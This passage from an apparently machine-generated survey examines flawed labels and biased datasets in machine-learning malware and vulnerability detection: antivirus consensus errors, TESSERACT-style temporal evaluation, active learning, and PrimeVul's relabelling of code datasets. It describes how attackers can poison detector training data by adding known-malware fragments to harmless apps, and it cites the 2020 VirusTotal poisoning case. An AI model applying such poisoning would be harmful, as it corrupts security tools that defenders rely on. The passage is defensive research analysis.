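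Engines may also follow one another. The study counted how often an engine changed its verdict on a file within a week of another engine making the same change. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit often did so after many different engines. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites this result as showing that copying labels is widespread in the antivirus industry. Zhu and colleagues were more cautious, noting that two engines might both react to an outside blacklist, one more slowly than the other. In a shorter test on Android apps, the same four engines tended to lead rather than follow, which also makes a fixed habit of copying less likely. Whatever the cause, a verdict that depends on another verdict adds little evidence to a vote count.

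### When the engines agree on the wrong name

Engines also name the family a piece of malware belongs to, and researchers train classifiers on those names. Vendors use different names for the same family, so programs such as AVClass2 and ClarAVy reconcile them into one. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues) checked the results against 276 technical reports by security companies and independent analysts. Its dataset contains 8,172 Android malware samples from 187 families.

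Among these samples, AVClass2 and ClarAVy each found only 37 that no engine had flagged as malicious. A high detection threshold would still have excluded some families. Every RelayNFC sample, for example, had 12 to 14 detections and would have counted as benign at a threshold of 15.

The family names were much less reliable. AVClass2 and ClarAVy both named a family for 7,243 samples, and for 1,838 of those (25%) they agreed on a name that contradicted the expert report, which Bai and colleagues call "misleading consensus". For example, both often assigned the banking trojan Godfather to Cerberus, the older family it descends from.

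They then trained a family classifier called AndMFC on each set of names and scored it against the expert reports:

| Source of the training labels | Labels that match the reports | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reports | 100% | 96.7% |
| ClarAVy | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| AVClass2 | 57.5% | 54.5% |
| Kaspersky alone | 44.8% | 43.5% |

The last two columns are almost the same, which suggests that the classifier learned the wrong names about as thoroughly as the right ones. Random errors did far less damage. When Bai and colleagues gave the classifier as many wrong labels as ClarAVy had produced, but assigned them at random, its accuracy was 88%. Random mistakes largely cancel out across a family, but the classifier can learn a wrong name if the family nearly always carries it. Experiments that flip labels at random may therefore badly underestimate the harm from real labelling errors.

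Part of the drop from 96.7% comes only from differences in naming. A classifier that groups all Godfather samples together but labels them Cerberus scores zero on them, even though the grouping is correct. On a measure of grouping alone, the ClarAVy-trained classifier scored 86%, compared with 97% for the one trained on expert labels. The reports can also be wrong, and their writers may have consulted the same antivirus products. One sample had different family names in a Kaspersky report and an IBM report, and Bai and colleagues dropped it because they could not tell which was right.

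### Forged labels

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could create wrong labels on purpose, which they call label spoofing. Antivirus engines often recognise malware by matching fragments of files they already know. An attacker can add such a fragment to a harmless app without changing what the app does. The engines then flag the app, correctly in the sense that it contains a fragment of known malware, and researchers who count an app as malware when enough engines flag it add it to their training data. Because the app still behaves like a harmless one, a model trained on it learns to associate harmless features with malware.

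The attacker needs no access to the model or its training data. The attack works only if the people building the training set collect the altered apps and trust the verdicts, and if their software ignores the part of the app that holds the added file. Three widely used methods of computing Android features (Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan) ignore that part. The attack can work even if antivirus companies do not train their own engines on VirusTotal submissions.

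The first step worked on the real service. Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 altered apps, and VirusTotal's engines flagged all of them. On average, 13 of 62 engines flagged each app, well above a threshold of 2 or 4, though most of the apps would probably have escaped a threshold of 15. As a control, the researchers unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 harmless apps without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them. VirusTotal deleted the 160 altered apps at the researchers' request.

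They simulated the later steps to avoid polluting data that other people use. They trained detectors on 80% of a set of about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, with some of the harmless training apps relabelled as malware. The table shows recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and lists the poisoned apps as a share of the whole training set.

| Detector | No poisoning | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
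|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin features, linear model | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Drebin features, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Drebin features, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| MaMaDroid features, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| MalScan features, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Recall falls because the poisoned model gives harmless apps higher scores. To keep false alarms at 0.1%, its owner has to raise the alert threshold, so the model misses more malware. The results varied a lot between runs, so the effect of 1% poisoning is clear only for the neural network, and even there it is uncertain. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same poisoning reduced no detector's recall by more than about two points. Poisoning 10% of the training set would require someone to collect about 3,300 altered apps.

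A targeted version needs far less data. The aim was to make detectors flag one harmless app, TikTok, while working normally on everything else. With five slightly different copies of TikTok labelled as malware, or 0.015% of the training set, four of the five detectors flagged the real TikTok in every run at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the random forests still flagged TikTok in 80% or 90% of runs, but the linear model never did, even with 1,000 copies. The copies were lists of features rather than working apps, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could build them. An altered copy would also lose TikTok's digital signature, and a vendor could protect well-known apps by keeping a list of genuine signatures.

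### The VirusTotal incident of 2020

Something similar may already have happened. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2020 case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had arrived on a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples had the same compile time and equivalent text strings, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool to rewrite one original file into many variants. Many of the variants did not run, but several vendors still classified them as the same ransomware.

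The catalogue entry also states that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise this family, but this is an inference. The entry identifies no model that became less accurate and gives no error rates from before and after the uploads. It does not establish who uploaded the files or why, and someone merely trying out the rewriting tool could have left the same traces. The incident is good evidence that outsiders can get broken files labelled as malware in bulk, but it provides little evidence of how much harm such files do.

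### What each remedy costs and misses

The easiest precaution is to scan a file on three consecutive days and ignore one-day glitches. In the year-long study, removing glitches cut the share of files with changing labels from 41.6% to 14.3% at a threshold of one engine. According to Zhu and colleagues, waiting for months helps little more, because engines keep changing their verdicts. It also delays the use of the newest malware, which a detector most needs to learn from. VirusTotal does not rescan files automatically, so researchers with large collections must request every scan within a daily limit (20,000 requests under Salem's academic licence). Even years of rescanning may not correct an error. Salem and colleagues followed an email app that a student had turned into ransomware, and no engine flagged it in about three years.

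Weighting the engines deals with duplicate votes. The simple form counts a cluster of near-identical engines as one or two votes instead of six, which takes almost no work beyond keeping the list of clusters up to date. Maat trains a random forest to turn a whole VirusTotal report into a label. Its training set was about 49,000 apps with known labels, all older than the newest test apps. The better versions, which used only the verdicts of the most informative engines, performed nearly as well as the best possible threshold for months.

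Other versions of Maat learned spurious rules. One decision tree labelled new apps malicious when an engine called Babable was missing from the report, which happened to give the right answer on the test apps. The test included only 34 malicious apps, ten of them recent. Weighting the engines cannot identify malware that they all miss, and label spoofing also defeats it if the trusted engines recognise the added fragment.

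Noise cleaning looks for labels that do not fit the data. Arp and colleagues tried a method that found 84% of randomly flipped labels, but forged labels are harder to find. Lan and colleagues tested a defence called Deep k-NN, which compares each training example with its nearest neighbours and removes it if its label differs from theirs. With 10% of the data poisoned, the defence raised the neural network's recall by about 20 points but lowered the boosted trees' recall by the same amount. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it failed almost completely against the TikTok attack, probably because the forged copies were one another's nearest neighbours and had the same labels.

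The defence also did harm when there was no attack, cutting the MalScan detector's recall from 66.8% to 18.5% or less at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Filtering family names by ClarAVy's own confidence score did less harm, but the setting that Bai and colleagues recommend kept only 2,662 of their 8,172 samples. AndMFC's accuracy rose to 85%, but its F1 score, averaged over families, was still 40 points lower than with expert labels on the same samples.

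Expert analysis is the only one of these remedies that does not depend on the engines' verdicts, but it is too slow for whole datasets. Experts can instead check a random sample to estimate the error rate. If 5% of labels are wrong, a sample of 400 files will give an estimate within about two percentage points of the true rate, 19 times out of 20. The same sample would have only a 6% chance of including any of the five forged TikTok copies among roughly 32,900 training files. Experts would do better to spend some of their time on suspicious cases, such as files with nearly identical features and opposite labels. Such a search would find the forged copies as long as the genuine TikTok was also in the collection.

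## Android malware detectors tested on later apps

A detector can learn the wrong thing from correctly labeled examples if the malicious and harmless ones come from different places. Much Android research draws on AndroZoo, an archive of apps from Google Play, several Chinese app stores and other sources, which also records how many antivirus engines flag each app. Arp and colleagues found that an app picked at random from AndroZoo has about an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, while one flagged by at least ten engines has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese store. Researchers who ignore this difference will probably build datasets in which most harmless apps come from Google Play and most malicious ones from Chinese stores.

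To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets that shared the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. One also contained 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese stores Anzhi and AppChina, and the other 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. At least ten antivirus engines had flagged each malicious app. They trained a linear classifier on each dataset, using the features of two published detectors. DREBIN, which shares its name with the app collection, records which permissions, system functions and web addresses appear in an app's files. OPSEQS uses sequences of low-level instructions.

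| | DREBIN, Chinese-market malware | DREBIN, Google Play only | OPSEQS, Chinese-market malware | OPSEQS, Google Play only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| F1 score | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.722 |

With Google Play apps alone, DREBIN missed an extra 118 of every 1,000 malicious apps. Accuracy barely changed because benign apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one and the extra misses were only about 1% of all classifications.

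The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards a benign verdict. An app might contain it simply to link to a page where users can leave a rating, and apps written for Chinese stores have less use for such a link. The address suggests where an app was distributed but has nothing to do with whether it steals data. Malware on Google Play can easily contain it too.

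Even the lower scores are too high, because Arp and colleagues deliberately ignored the dates of the apps in this experiment.

### Keeping the future out of training

Random splits, such as those used in cross-validation, ignore when each app appeared. If a new malware family appears in the last month that a dataset covers, a random split puts some of its members in the training set, so the detector is trained on the family before it is tested on it. The same goes for harmless apps that use newly released Android functions.

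TESSERACT, a method that Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues published in 2019, was meant to prevent this. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, summarise its three rules, which amount to the following:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Benign and malicious apps must come from the same time window. If the malware is older than the benign apps, a model can separate the classes by age.
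- About 10% of the test apps should be malicious, which was TESSERACT's estimate of the real share.

The last rule matters because precision, and therefore the F1 score, depends on the proportion of test apps that are malicious. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has an F1 score of 0.92 if half the apps are malicious, but 0.77 if a tenth are.

TESSERACT also introduced a summary score called area under time (AUT). The tester splits the test data into N successive periods and computes a score for each, f₁ to f_N. AUT is the mean, over successive pairs of periods, of each pair's average score:

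AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

If a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four consecutive periods, the averages of neighboring scores are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and their mean, the AUT, is 0.70. A detector that scored 0.7 in every period would have the same AUT, as would one that improved from 0.5 to 0.9 through the same scores in reverse, so AUT needs to be shown with a graph of the score in each period.

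### Two datasets that follow the rules and disagree

APIGraph and Transcendent are two large Android datasets that follow TESSERACT's rules. Chow and colleagues ran five detectors on both, using only apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained each detector on one year's apps and tested it on the next year's, for every pair of consecutive years. The table gives the mean AUT, based on F1 scores.

| Detector | Method | APIGraph | Transcendent |
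|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Linear model | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepDREBIN | Neural network on DREBIN's features | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | Random forest on the graph of which functions call which | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| RAMDA | Neural network on permissions and sensitive functions | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| HCC | Neural network that also learns from family names | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Every detector scored between 0.16 and 0.20 lower on Transcendent than on APIGraph. The choice of dataset made more difference than the choice between DREBIN and HCC, so a researcher would learn almost nothing about the detectors by comparing a new one's score on APIGraph with an old one's score on Transcendent. Chow and colleagues traced the gap to five possible sources of bias.

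APIGraph dates each app by its first submission to VirusTotal, while Transcendent uses the date stored in the app's code file. Attackers can easily change the stored date, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. The stored date also hides the return of old malware. Chow and colleagues applied Transcendent's sampling method to AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and again as it stood in 2025. For 2017 and 2018, the samples from the 2025 version had more malware from already known families.

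Third-party dates did not work well either. The team compared the upload date with the date of first submission to VirusTotal for 430,000 apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023. For malware in 2023, the VirusTotal dates tracked the upload dates no better than random later dates did. The team therefore recommends using the date on which the store published the app.

A detector's ranking can depend on which years it is tested on. On Transcendent, MalScan scored 0.45, 0.42 and 0.53 in the first three pairs of years and 0.83 in the last. Testing only on 2018 would have put it above DREBIN and HCC, which beat it in all the earlier tests. Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several splits. By that measure, DREBIN (mean 0.72, standard deviation 0.06) is slightly better and steadier than DeepDREBIN (0.70 and 0.10), although four splits are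 too few to confirm such a small difference.

In APIGraph, nearly all the benign apps are on Google Play, while 82% of the malware comes from VirusShare, a malware archive. To measure the effect of this mixture, the team collected 60,000 apps, half from Google Play and half from all other sources, with equal numbers of benign and malicious apps in each half. DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.78 when trained and tested on Google Play apps, but only 0.27 when trained on Google Play apps and tested on those from other sources.

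In the most revealing test, the team took the benign apps from one half and the malware from the other. DREBIN's F1 score rose to 0.90, but it fell to 0.08 when the team swapped the sources in the test set. All five detectors scored between 0.06 and 0.14 after a swap in either direction. They had mostly learned where the apps came from, as the play.google.com feature had suggested. These tests used random splits, so the market effect is separate from any effect of time.

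A VirusTotal threshold also decides which apps enter a dataset. Researchers usually call an app benign only if no engine flags it, and discard apps with some detections but fewer than the threshold. In AndroZoo, a threshold of 4 discards more than 56% of the apps that at least one engine flags. APIGraph's threshold was 15, which leaves the malware with the most agreement among engines. Chow and colleagues imitated APIGraph's sampling at lower thresholds and tested HCC on the resulting datasets.

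| Threshold | AUT, whole test period | AUT, last 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (original dataset) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The detector hardly seemed to age on the original dataset but clearly declined on the more inclusive one. The team recommends a threshold of 2 because it keeps more of the real population, though it also lets in more false detections. The fall from 0.84 to 0.68 could come from harder malware, worse labels or both, and the experiment cannot separate them. On Transcendent, changing the threshold made no clear difference.

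**Dataset size.** The team found no stated reason for the size of any dataset it surveyed. A general statistical formula put the smallest representative sample of Android apps at 26,947. Only 206 of those apps were malicious, and the detectors learned almost nothing from the sample. Applying the formula to each class separately gave 19,645 malicious apps and 26,946 benign ones, and HCC scored 0.60. When the team kept the number of malicious apps the same and added benign apps until malware made up 10% of the dataset, HCC's score fell to 0.46.

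That last dataset follows all of the team's recommendations. It covers Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, and the best of the five detectors scored 0.46 on it. HCC scored 0.91 on APIGraph, which covers different years, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the biases. Still, a reader who knew only the APIGraph score would expect a far better detector.

Chow and colleagues then reviewed 527 papers on Android malware detection and found 42 datasets. Forty of them (95%) violated at least three of the five recommendations. Thirty-three were built without regard to the type of timestamp, and only seven came with tests on different time splits. These figures measure compliance with recommendations that the same team had just written, some of which are debatable, such as the threshold of 2. The two datasets that did best, Transcendent and TESSERACT's own, came from groups that share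 members with Chow's team. The survey is better evidence that researchers seldom consider these choices than that their results are wrong.

### Twelve years of decay

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, offer a longer view. Their dataset contains 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025 (2015 is missing), of which 369,906 are malware at a threshold of 4. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The results for LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, are typical:

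| Test apps | F1 score | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 (months held back from training) | 97.5% | 98.3% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 35.9% | 1.3% |

Nearly all of the decay came from missed malware. The false-positive rate fell, perhaps because harmless apps change less than malware does. A company that judged its detector by customers' complaints about false alarms would have concluded that the detector was improving.

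Scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022 and fell again in 2024. Part of the last drop has little to do with drift, because the dataset has only 794 malicious apps for 2024 and 23 for 2025. A detector that caught all 23 but wrongly flagged 1.3% of the 44,640 benign apps from 2025 would have an F1 score of about 7%. But those two years cannot account for the whole decline. Even if LightGBM had scored zero in both, its average over the other six years would be only 63%.

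Chow and colleagues object that LAMDA does not remove the biases they identified. The objection has some force, because if the mix of app stores changes from year to year, a detector will lose accuracy just as it did when moved from Google Play to other markets, and the loss will look as if it came from changes in malware over time. LAMDA therefore shows that an old detector does badly on newer AndroZoo apps, but leaves some doubt about how much of the loss is due to changes in malware itself.

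### Noticing drift and asking for help

Measuring recall on recent apps is the surest way to notice decay, but it requires labels, which arrive late. Drift detectors instead check the unlabelled apps for warning signs. CADE, for example, trains a neural network to turn each app into a short list of numbers, so that apps of one class lie close together. It then measures how far a new app lies from the centre of the nearest class, in units of that class's usual spread. In the LAMDA experiments, an app counted as drifted if this distance exceeded 3.5. The Transcendent method, which shares its name with the dataset, estimates how well the training examples support each verdict and rejects verdicts with too little support.

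A warning of this kind identifies an unfamiliar app without revealing whether it is malicious. The detector could label new apps itself and retrain on its own verdicts, but then it may learn its own mistakes. People could label them, but there are far too many. Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), in *CITADEL*, put the number of new malicious Android apps at more than 300,000 a month, and cite an estimate from 2016 that an analyst can review about 80 samples a day. At that rate, one month's malware would keep one analyst busy for more than ten years. (The estimate predates language models, so analysts may now be faster.)

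Active learning reduces the work by having experts label only the apps from which the model is likely to learn most. The number they can label in a month is the labelling budget. CITADEL, a system for doing this, works in a monthly cycle:

1. The current model classifies the month's apps.
2. A selection program gives each app a score and picks the highest-scoring ones, up to the budget.
3. Analysts label the selected apps.
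4. The model trains further on all the labelled apps, and also on the unlabelled ones.

The selection score adds together three quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the month's apps:

score = (1 − margin) + distance + (1 − confidence)

Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its verdict, margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts, and distance is how far the app lies from the nearest labelled app. If the model gives an app a 55% chance of being malicious and a 45% chance of being benign, its confidence is 0.55 and its margin is 0.10. With two classes, the margin is twice the confidence minus one, so the two are identical after rescaling. The formula therefore combines two criteria, uncertainty and unfamiliarity, and gives uncertainty double weight.

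To learn from the unlabelled apps, CITADEL makes two altered copies of each app's feature list, one with about 1% of the features flipped and one with about 5%. If the model is at least 95% confident about the lightly altered copy, it is trained to classify the heavily altered one the same way. This is meant to make the model rely on several signs of malice, so that it can still detect malware when malware authors drop one of them.

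### What a small labelling budget buys

Haque and colleagues trained CITADEL on LAMDA apps from 2013, with labels for only 40% of them, and tested it on apps from July 2014 to January 2025. They compared it with Chen-AL, which combines HCC with active learning, and with MORSE, an earlier method for learning from badly labelled malware.

| Labels per month | CITADEL, F1 score | CITADEL, recall | MORSE, F1 score | Chen-AL, F1 score |
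|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no updates) | 30.9% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 22.6% |
| 50 | 70.9% | 66.4% | 61.4% | 37.4% |
| 100 | 73.8% | 70.0% | 62.3% | 38.5% |
| 200 | 75.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 41.0% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 76.0% | 64.5% | 43.0% |

Labeling 50 apps, which would take one analyst less than a day at the 2016 rate, more than doubled CITADEL's F1 score. Labeling another 350 added only seven points. The choice of apps matters much more than the number labeled. When 400 apps were chosen at random each month, CITADEL's F1 score was 36.1%.

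Chen-AL is a weak baseline on LAMDA because it failed there, labelling about 90% of benign apps as malware. It worked properly on APIGraph with 400 labels a month, where it scored 92.4% to CITADEL's 93.5%. MORSE is a better baseline for judging CITADEL's advantage on LAMDA, and CITADEL's 13-point lead over it is still large.

Active learning did not work well for every kind of detector. Haque and colleagues also tested CITADEL on a smaller sample of LAMDA's apps, using the features of MaMaDroid, which summarise the order in which an app calls system functions. CITADEL's F1 score rose from 26.2% without updates to only 44.9% with 400 labels a month. The sample had a lower share of malware, which explains some of the difference, but the features may also lose information that more labels cannot restore.

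Methods like HCC assume a fully labelled training set, a problem that *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) addresses. The researchers trained detectors on the first year of a three-year collection of AndroZoo apps and tested them on the other two. They calculated AUT from the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages performance over all alert thresholds, so their scores are not comparable with the F1-based figures above. HCC scored 0.879 with full labels and 0.780 with partial labels, while SEED scored 0.855 with 20% of the labels. On BODMAS, a Windows malware dataset, SEED scored 0.810, compared with HCC's 0.795 with full labels and 0.613 with partial labels.

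SEED pairs each unlabelled app with a similar labelled one and trains the model to classify both the same way, so it doesn't need the altered copies that CITADEL makes. The two systems also use different rules to choose which apps to send to analysts. CITADEL favours apps that lie far from anything labelled. Amalapuram and colleagues tried this and found that the most distant apps were mostly benign, and that training on them biased the model. They got better results from apps close to the known examples, split evenly between those near the benign group and those near the malicious group. Yet CITADEL did well on APIGraph and LAMDA even when it selected by distance alone. The best rule seems to depend on how a model arranges the apps, so a company would have to test it on its own data.

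### Wrong labels and late labels

Some of LAMDA's apparent decay could come from bad labels. To check, Haque and colleagues made ten versions of the dataset, each with all the benign apps but only the malware that an exact number of engines had flagged, from 4 to 13. The decay was not much milder where more engines agreed, as it should have been if doubtful labels were the main cause. With exactly 4 detections, LightGBM's F1 score fell from 0.85 on the training years to 0.24 on 2016–2017 and 0.13 on the later years. With exactly 10, it fell from 0.86 to 0.20 and 0.16. Later changes of verdict also look too rare to explain the decay, since only 2,985 of the 369,906 malicious apps (0.8%) have since become benign according to VirusTotal, though the share is 5.2% for 2017.

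CITADEL's own noise test used APIGraph. The model's F1 score was 93.5% with correct labels, 91.3% with 10% of the labels flipped at random, 87.8% with 20%, 78.1% with 50%, and 70.0% with 90%. The last score is too high to be a sign of tolerance, because a two-class model trained on labels that are 90% wrong should learn the classes the wrong way round and score close to zero. Most likely, correct labels still reached the model, perhaps through the monthly updates. The results at low noise levels are more believable, but random flips do less damage than the consistent mistakes of antivirus products.

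SEED is designed to keep wrong labels from doing lasting damage. Like many systems that learn continually, it stores some old labelled apps and mixes them into later training so that the model does not forget them. A wrong label in this store would mislead the model every month. SEED therefore waits a fixed time before storing a newly labelled app, in case the label changes, but this does not help with errors that are never corrected.

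Arp and colleagues advise researchers to delay labelling until the verdicts have settled. Haque and colleagues note that antivirus vendors may take weeks to agree on a new variant, and Chow and colleagues allow a year for labels to stabilise. A year's wait is reasonable for a research dataset, but a detector in use has to be trained sooner, on verdicts that may still change.

Experiments with active learning mostly avoid this dilemma. In CITADEL's test, each month's selected apps were labeled immediately, and the model learned from them before the next month began. The labels came from the finished dataset, so they could include antivirus verdicts from long after the month in question. Such verdicts are another leak of future information into training, even though the apps are in chronological order. A more realistic test would give the model only the verdicts that existed on each date and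 delay the analysts' labels by as long as real analysts take.

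## Vulnerability detectors trained on flawed code datasets

Vulnerabilities are mistakes in programs that attackers can exploit. A model that recognised them in source code would let developers repair them before release, but training one takes thousands of labelled examples. Researchers get most of their labels from the records developers leave when they fix a bug.

Developers save each change to a program as a commit, which preserves the code before and after. Public databases such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describe known flaws, and researchers use them to find the commits that fixed each one. They label the old version of each function (a named block of code that does one job) changed by the commit as vulnerable, and they label the new version and any unchanged functions as benign. A classifier, often a language model already trained on large amounts of code, splits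 each function into tokens (words, symbols or parts of words) and computes a probability that the function is vulnerable. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the labels.

### What a bug fix says about a function

This labelling rule assumes that a security fix changes only vulnerable functions, but developers often use the same commit to tidy spacing, add a feature or adjust other functions to match the fix. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the labels in popular datasets with human reviewers' judgements and looked for exact copies of test functions in the training data.

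| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that were right | Vulnerable test functions also in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE (also called Devign) | 24% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | 25% | 12.7% |
| CVEFixes | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 3.3% |

The CodeXGLUE figure is based on 50 functions, and the other three accuracy figures come from an earlier study. CodeXGLUE's accuracy was low even though its makers had paid people to pick out the security-related commits. Many of the commits they picked fixed no security flaw, and the makers then labelled every function in them by the usual rule. All these checks covered only functions labelled vulnerable, and some of the "benign" functions presumably contain undiscovered flaws.

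A single function often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable, so better reviewers would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a function copies a user's name into a space of 64 characters without checking its length. The program is safe if every function that calls it rejects long names first, but vulnerable if one caller doesn't. The developer can add the missing check to either the copying function or that caller. Whichever function receives the check is labeled vulnerable, so the same code in the copying function can be labeled vulnerable or benign depending on where the developer made the fix.

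*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) found that in nine in ten papers from the preceding five years, the task was to decide whether a function contains a flaw, given only the function. In almost all the cases it examined, it was impossible to tell without knowing how the rest of the program used the function. A classifier can still score well on such a task, but only by relying on something other than the flaw.

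### VulDeePecker and the buffer sizes

Arp and colleagues found signs of this in VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerable code. They examined the part of its dataset that concerns buffers, which are fixed-size areas of memory. A program that writes past the end of a buffer can crash or let an attacker take control. This part of the dataset contained 39,757 code snippets, of which 10,444 (26%) were labeled "vulnerable". Some snippets came from the NVD and others from SARD, a collection of test programs.

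While classifying a sample of snippets by hand, the researchers noticed that certain buffer sizes seemed to appear in only one class. A full count showed that this was nearly true. Benign snippets contained 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 and 96 of the 100 buffers of size 1,024. About 74% of all snippets are benign, so if a size were unrelated to the label, about 74% of its buffers should be in benign snippets. Size 100, by far the most common size listed, is fairly close at 68%.

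A model that learned "size 32 means safe" would do well on this dataset and badly elsewhere. It is unclear whether VulDeePecker learned this rule, because its preprocessing replaces every number with a placeholder such as INT1, so the network never receives the size. Arp and colleagues therefore used a method that measures how much each token contributes to a verdict. INT1 was among the ten most important tokens in 70.8% of the training snippets, and an opening bracket in 61.1%. They concluded that the network relied on combinations of such artefacts. However, the snippets are at most 50 tokens long, so very common tokens would often reach the top ten anyway.

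A comparison with a simpler model provides stronger evidence. Arp and colleagues trained a linear classifier on sequences of three tokens, without including each sequence's position in the snippet. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, it had a recall of 96.3%, against 81.8% for VulDeePecker, and it was 18 times smaller. The area under the ROC curve, a standard summary score, was almost the same for both (0.986 and 0.984) and would not have shown this difference. If a model can do this well without using most of the order of the code, the dataset is a poor test of whether a network can follow a program's logic.

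Even the linear model's result depends on the unusually high share of vulnerable snippets. Its precision works out to about 92% when 26% of the snippets are vulnerable, but would be about 50% if only 3% were, assuming the same recall and false-positive rate.

After the preprocessing, neither a network nor a person could tell from the remaining code whether some of the labels were right. Whether data fits into a buffer depends on the data's length and the buffer's size. Cutting a snippet off at 50 tokens can remove the data's length, and the placeholders hide the buffer's size.

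### PrimeVul, a cleaner test from 2024

Ding and colleagues tried to repair the data. They merged the commits of four datasets, left out CodeXGLUE because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security, and built a new dataset called PrimeVul in these steps:

1. Strip spaces, tabs and line breaks from every function, then delete exact duplicates. DiverseVul's makers had also removed duplicates but had skipped the stripping, so copies with different spacing survived.
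2. Label a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function that a security commit changed, or if the NVD's description of the flaw names it. The description may instead name the file, provided the commit changed no other function there.
3. Sort everything by date. The oldest 80% is for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing, with all functions from one commit kept together.

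The resulting dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions from 755 projects. Reviewers agreed with 86% of the labels from the sole-function rule and 92% of those from the NVD rule. With samples of 50, either figure could be off by about ten points, but both are far higher than the figures for the older large datasets.

Ding and colleagues then trained five language models on BigVul and tested them on both BigVul and PrimeVul. They also trained the models on PrimeVul. The table gives F1 scores.

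| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.9% | 5.8% | 19.7% |
| CodeBERT | 62.9% | 4.5% | 20.9% |
| UniXcoder | 65.5% | 1.9% | 21.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 68.3% | 3.1% | 18.1% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3% | 1.9% | 19.6% |

StarCoder2's score fell from 68.26% on BigVul to 3.09% on PrimeVul. This commonly quoted drop exaggerates the effect of a cleaner test, because the model that scored 3.09% was still trained on BigVul's bad labels. When trained on PrimeVul, the same model scored 18.05%, still a loss of 50 points. The two datasets also differ in dates, projects and share of vulnerable code, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss comes from duplicates and how much from wrong labels.

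Accuracy is a misleading measure here because most of the test functions are benign. UniXcoder classified 97.3% of them correctly, about the same as a program that called everything benign, but its F1 score was 1.9%. Ding and colleagues preferred to measure the share of vulnerable functions a model misses when its false-positive rate is at most 0.5%. By that measure, StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, missed 89.6%. It found about 72 of the 695 vulnerable functions in the PrimeVul test set, with up to 126 false alarms. Penalising missed vulnerabilities more heavily during training barely helped.

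A second test paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version, which shared at least 80% of its text. A model had to classify both correctly. GPT-4, told to reason step by step, did so for 12.9% of pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing.

GPT-4 looks worse than random guessing here largely because of how the test is scored. Random guessing labels the vulnerable and repaired versions independently, so it gets both right in about a quarter of pairs. GPT-4 gave both versions the same answer in 79% of pairs, which is natural for nearly identical texts, and every such pair counts as a failure. The published results imply that it flagged 67.2% of the vulnerable versions and 62.6% of the repaired ones, a gap of 4.6 points, which is very poor but slightly better than chance. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) argues that function-level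 scores in general depend more on how often a model answers "vulnerable" than on its ability. On one such benchmark it cites, every model from a small open one to GPT-4.1-mini scored between 49% and 54%.

Researchers still rely on PrimeVul. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses the dataset's pairs as the common benchmark for comparing detection systems that look up similar known flaws before answering.

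### Leaked tests and functions cut short

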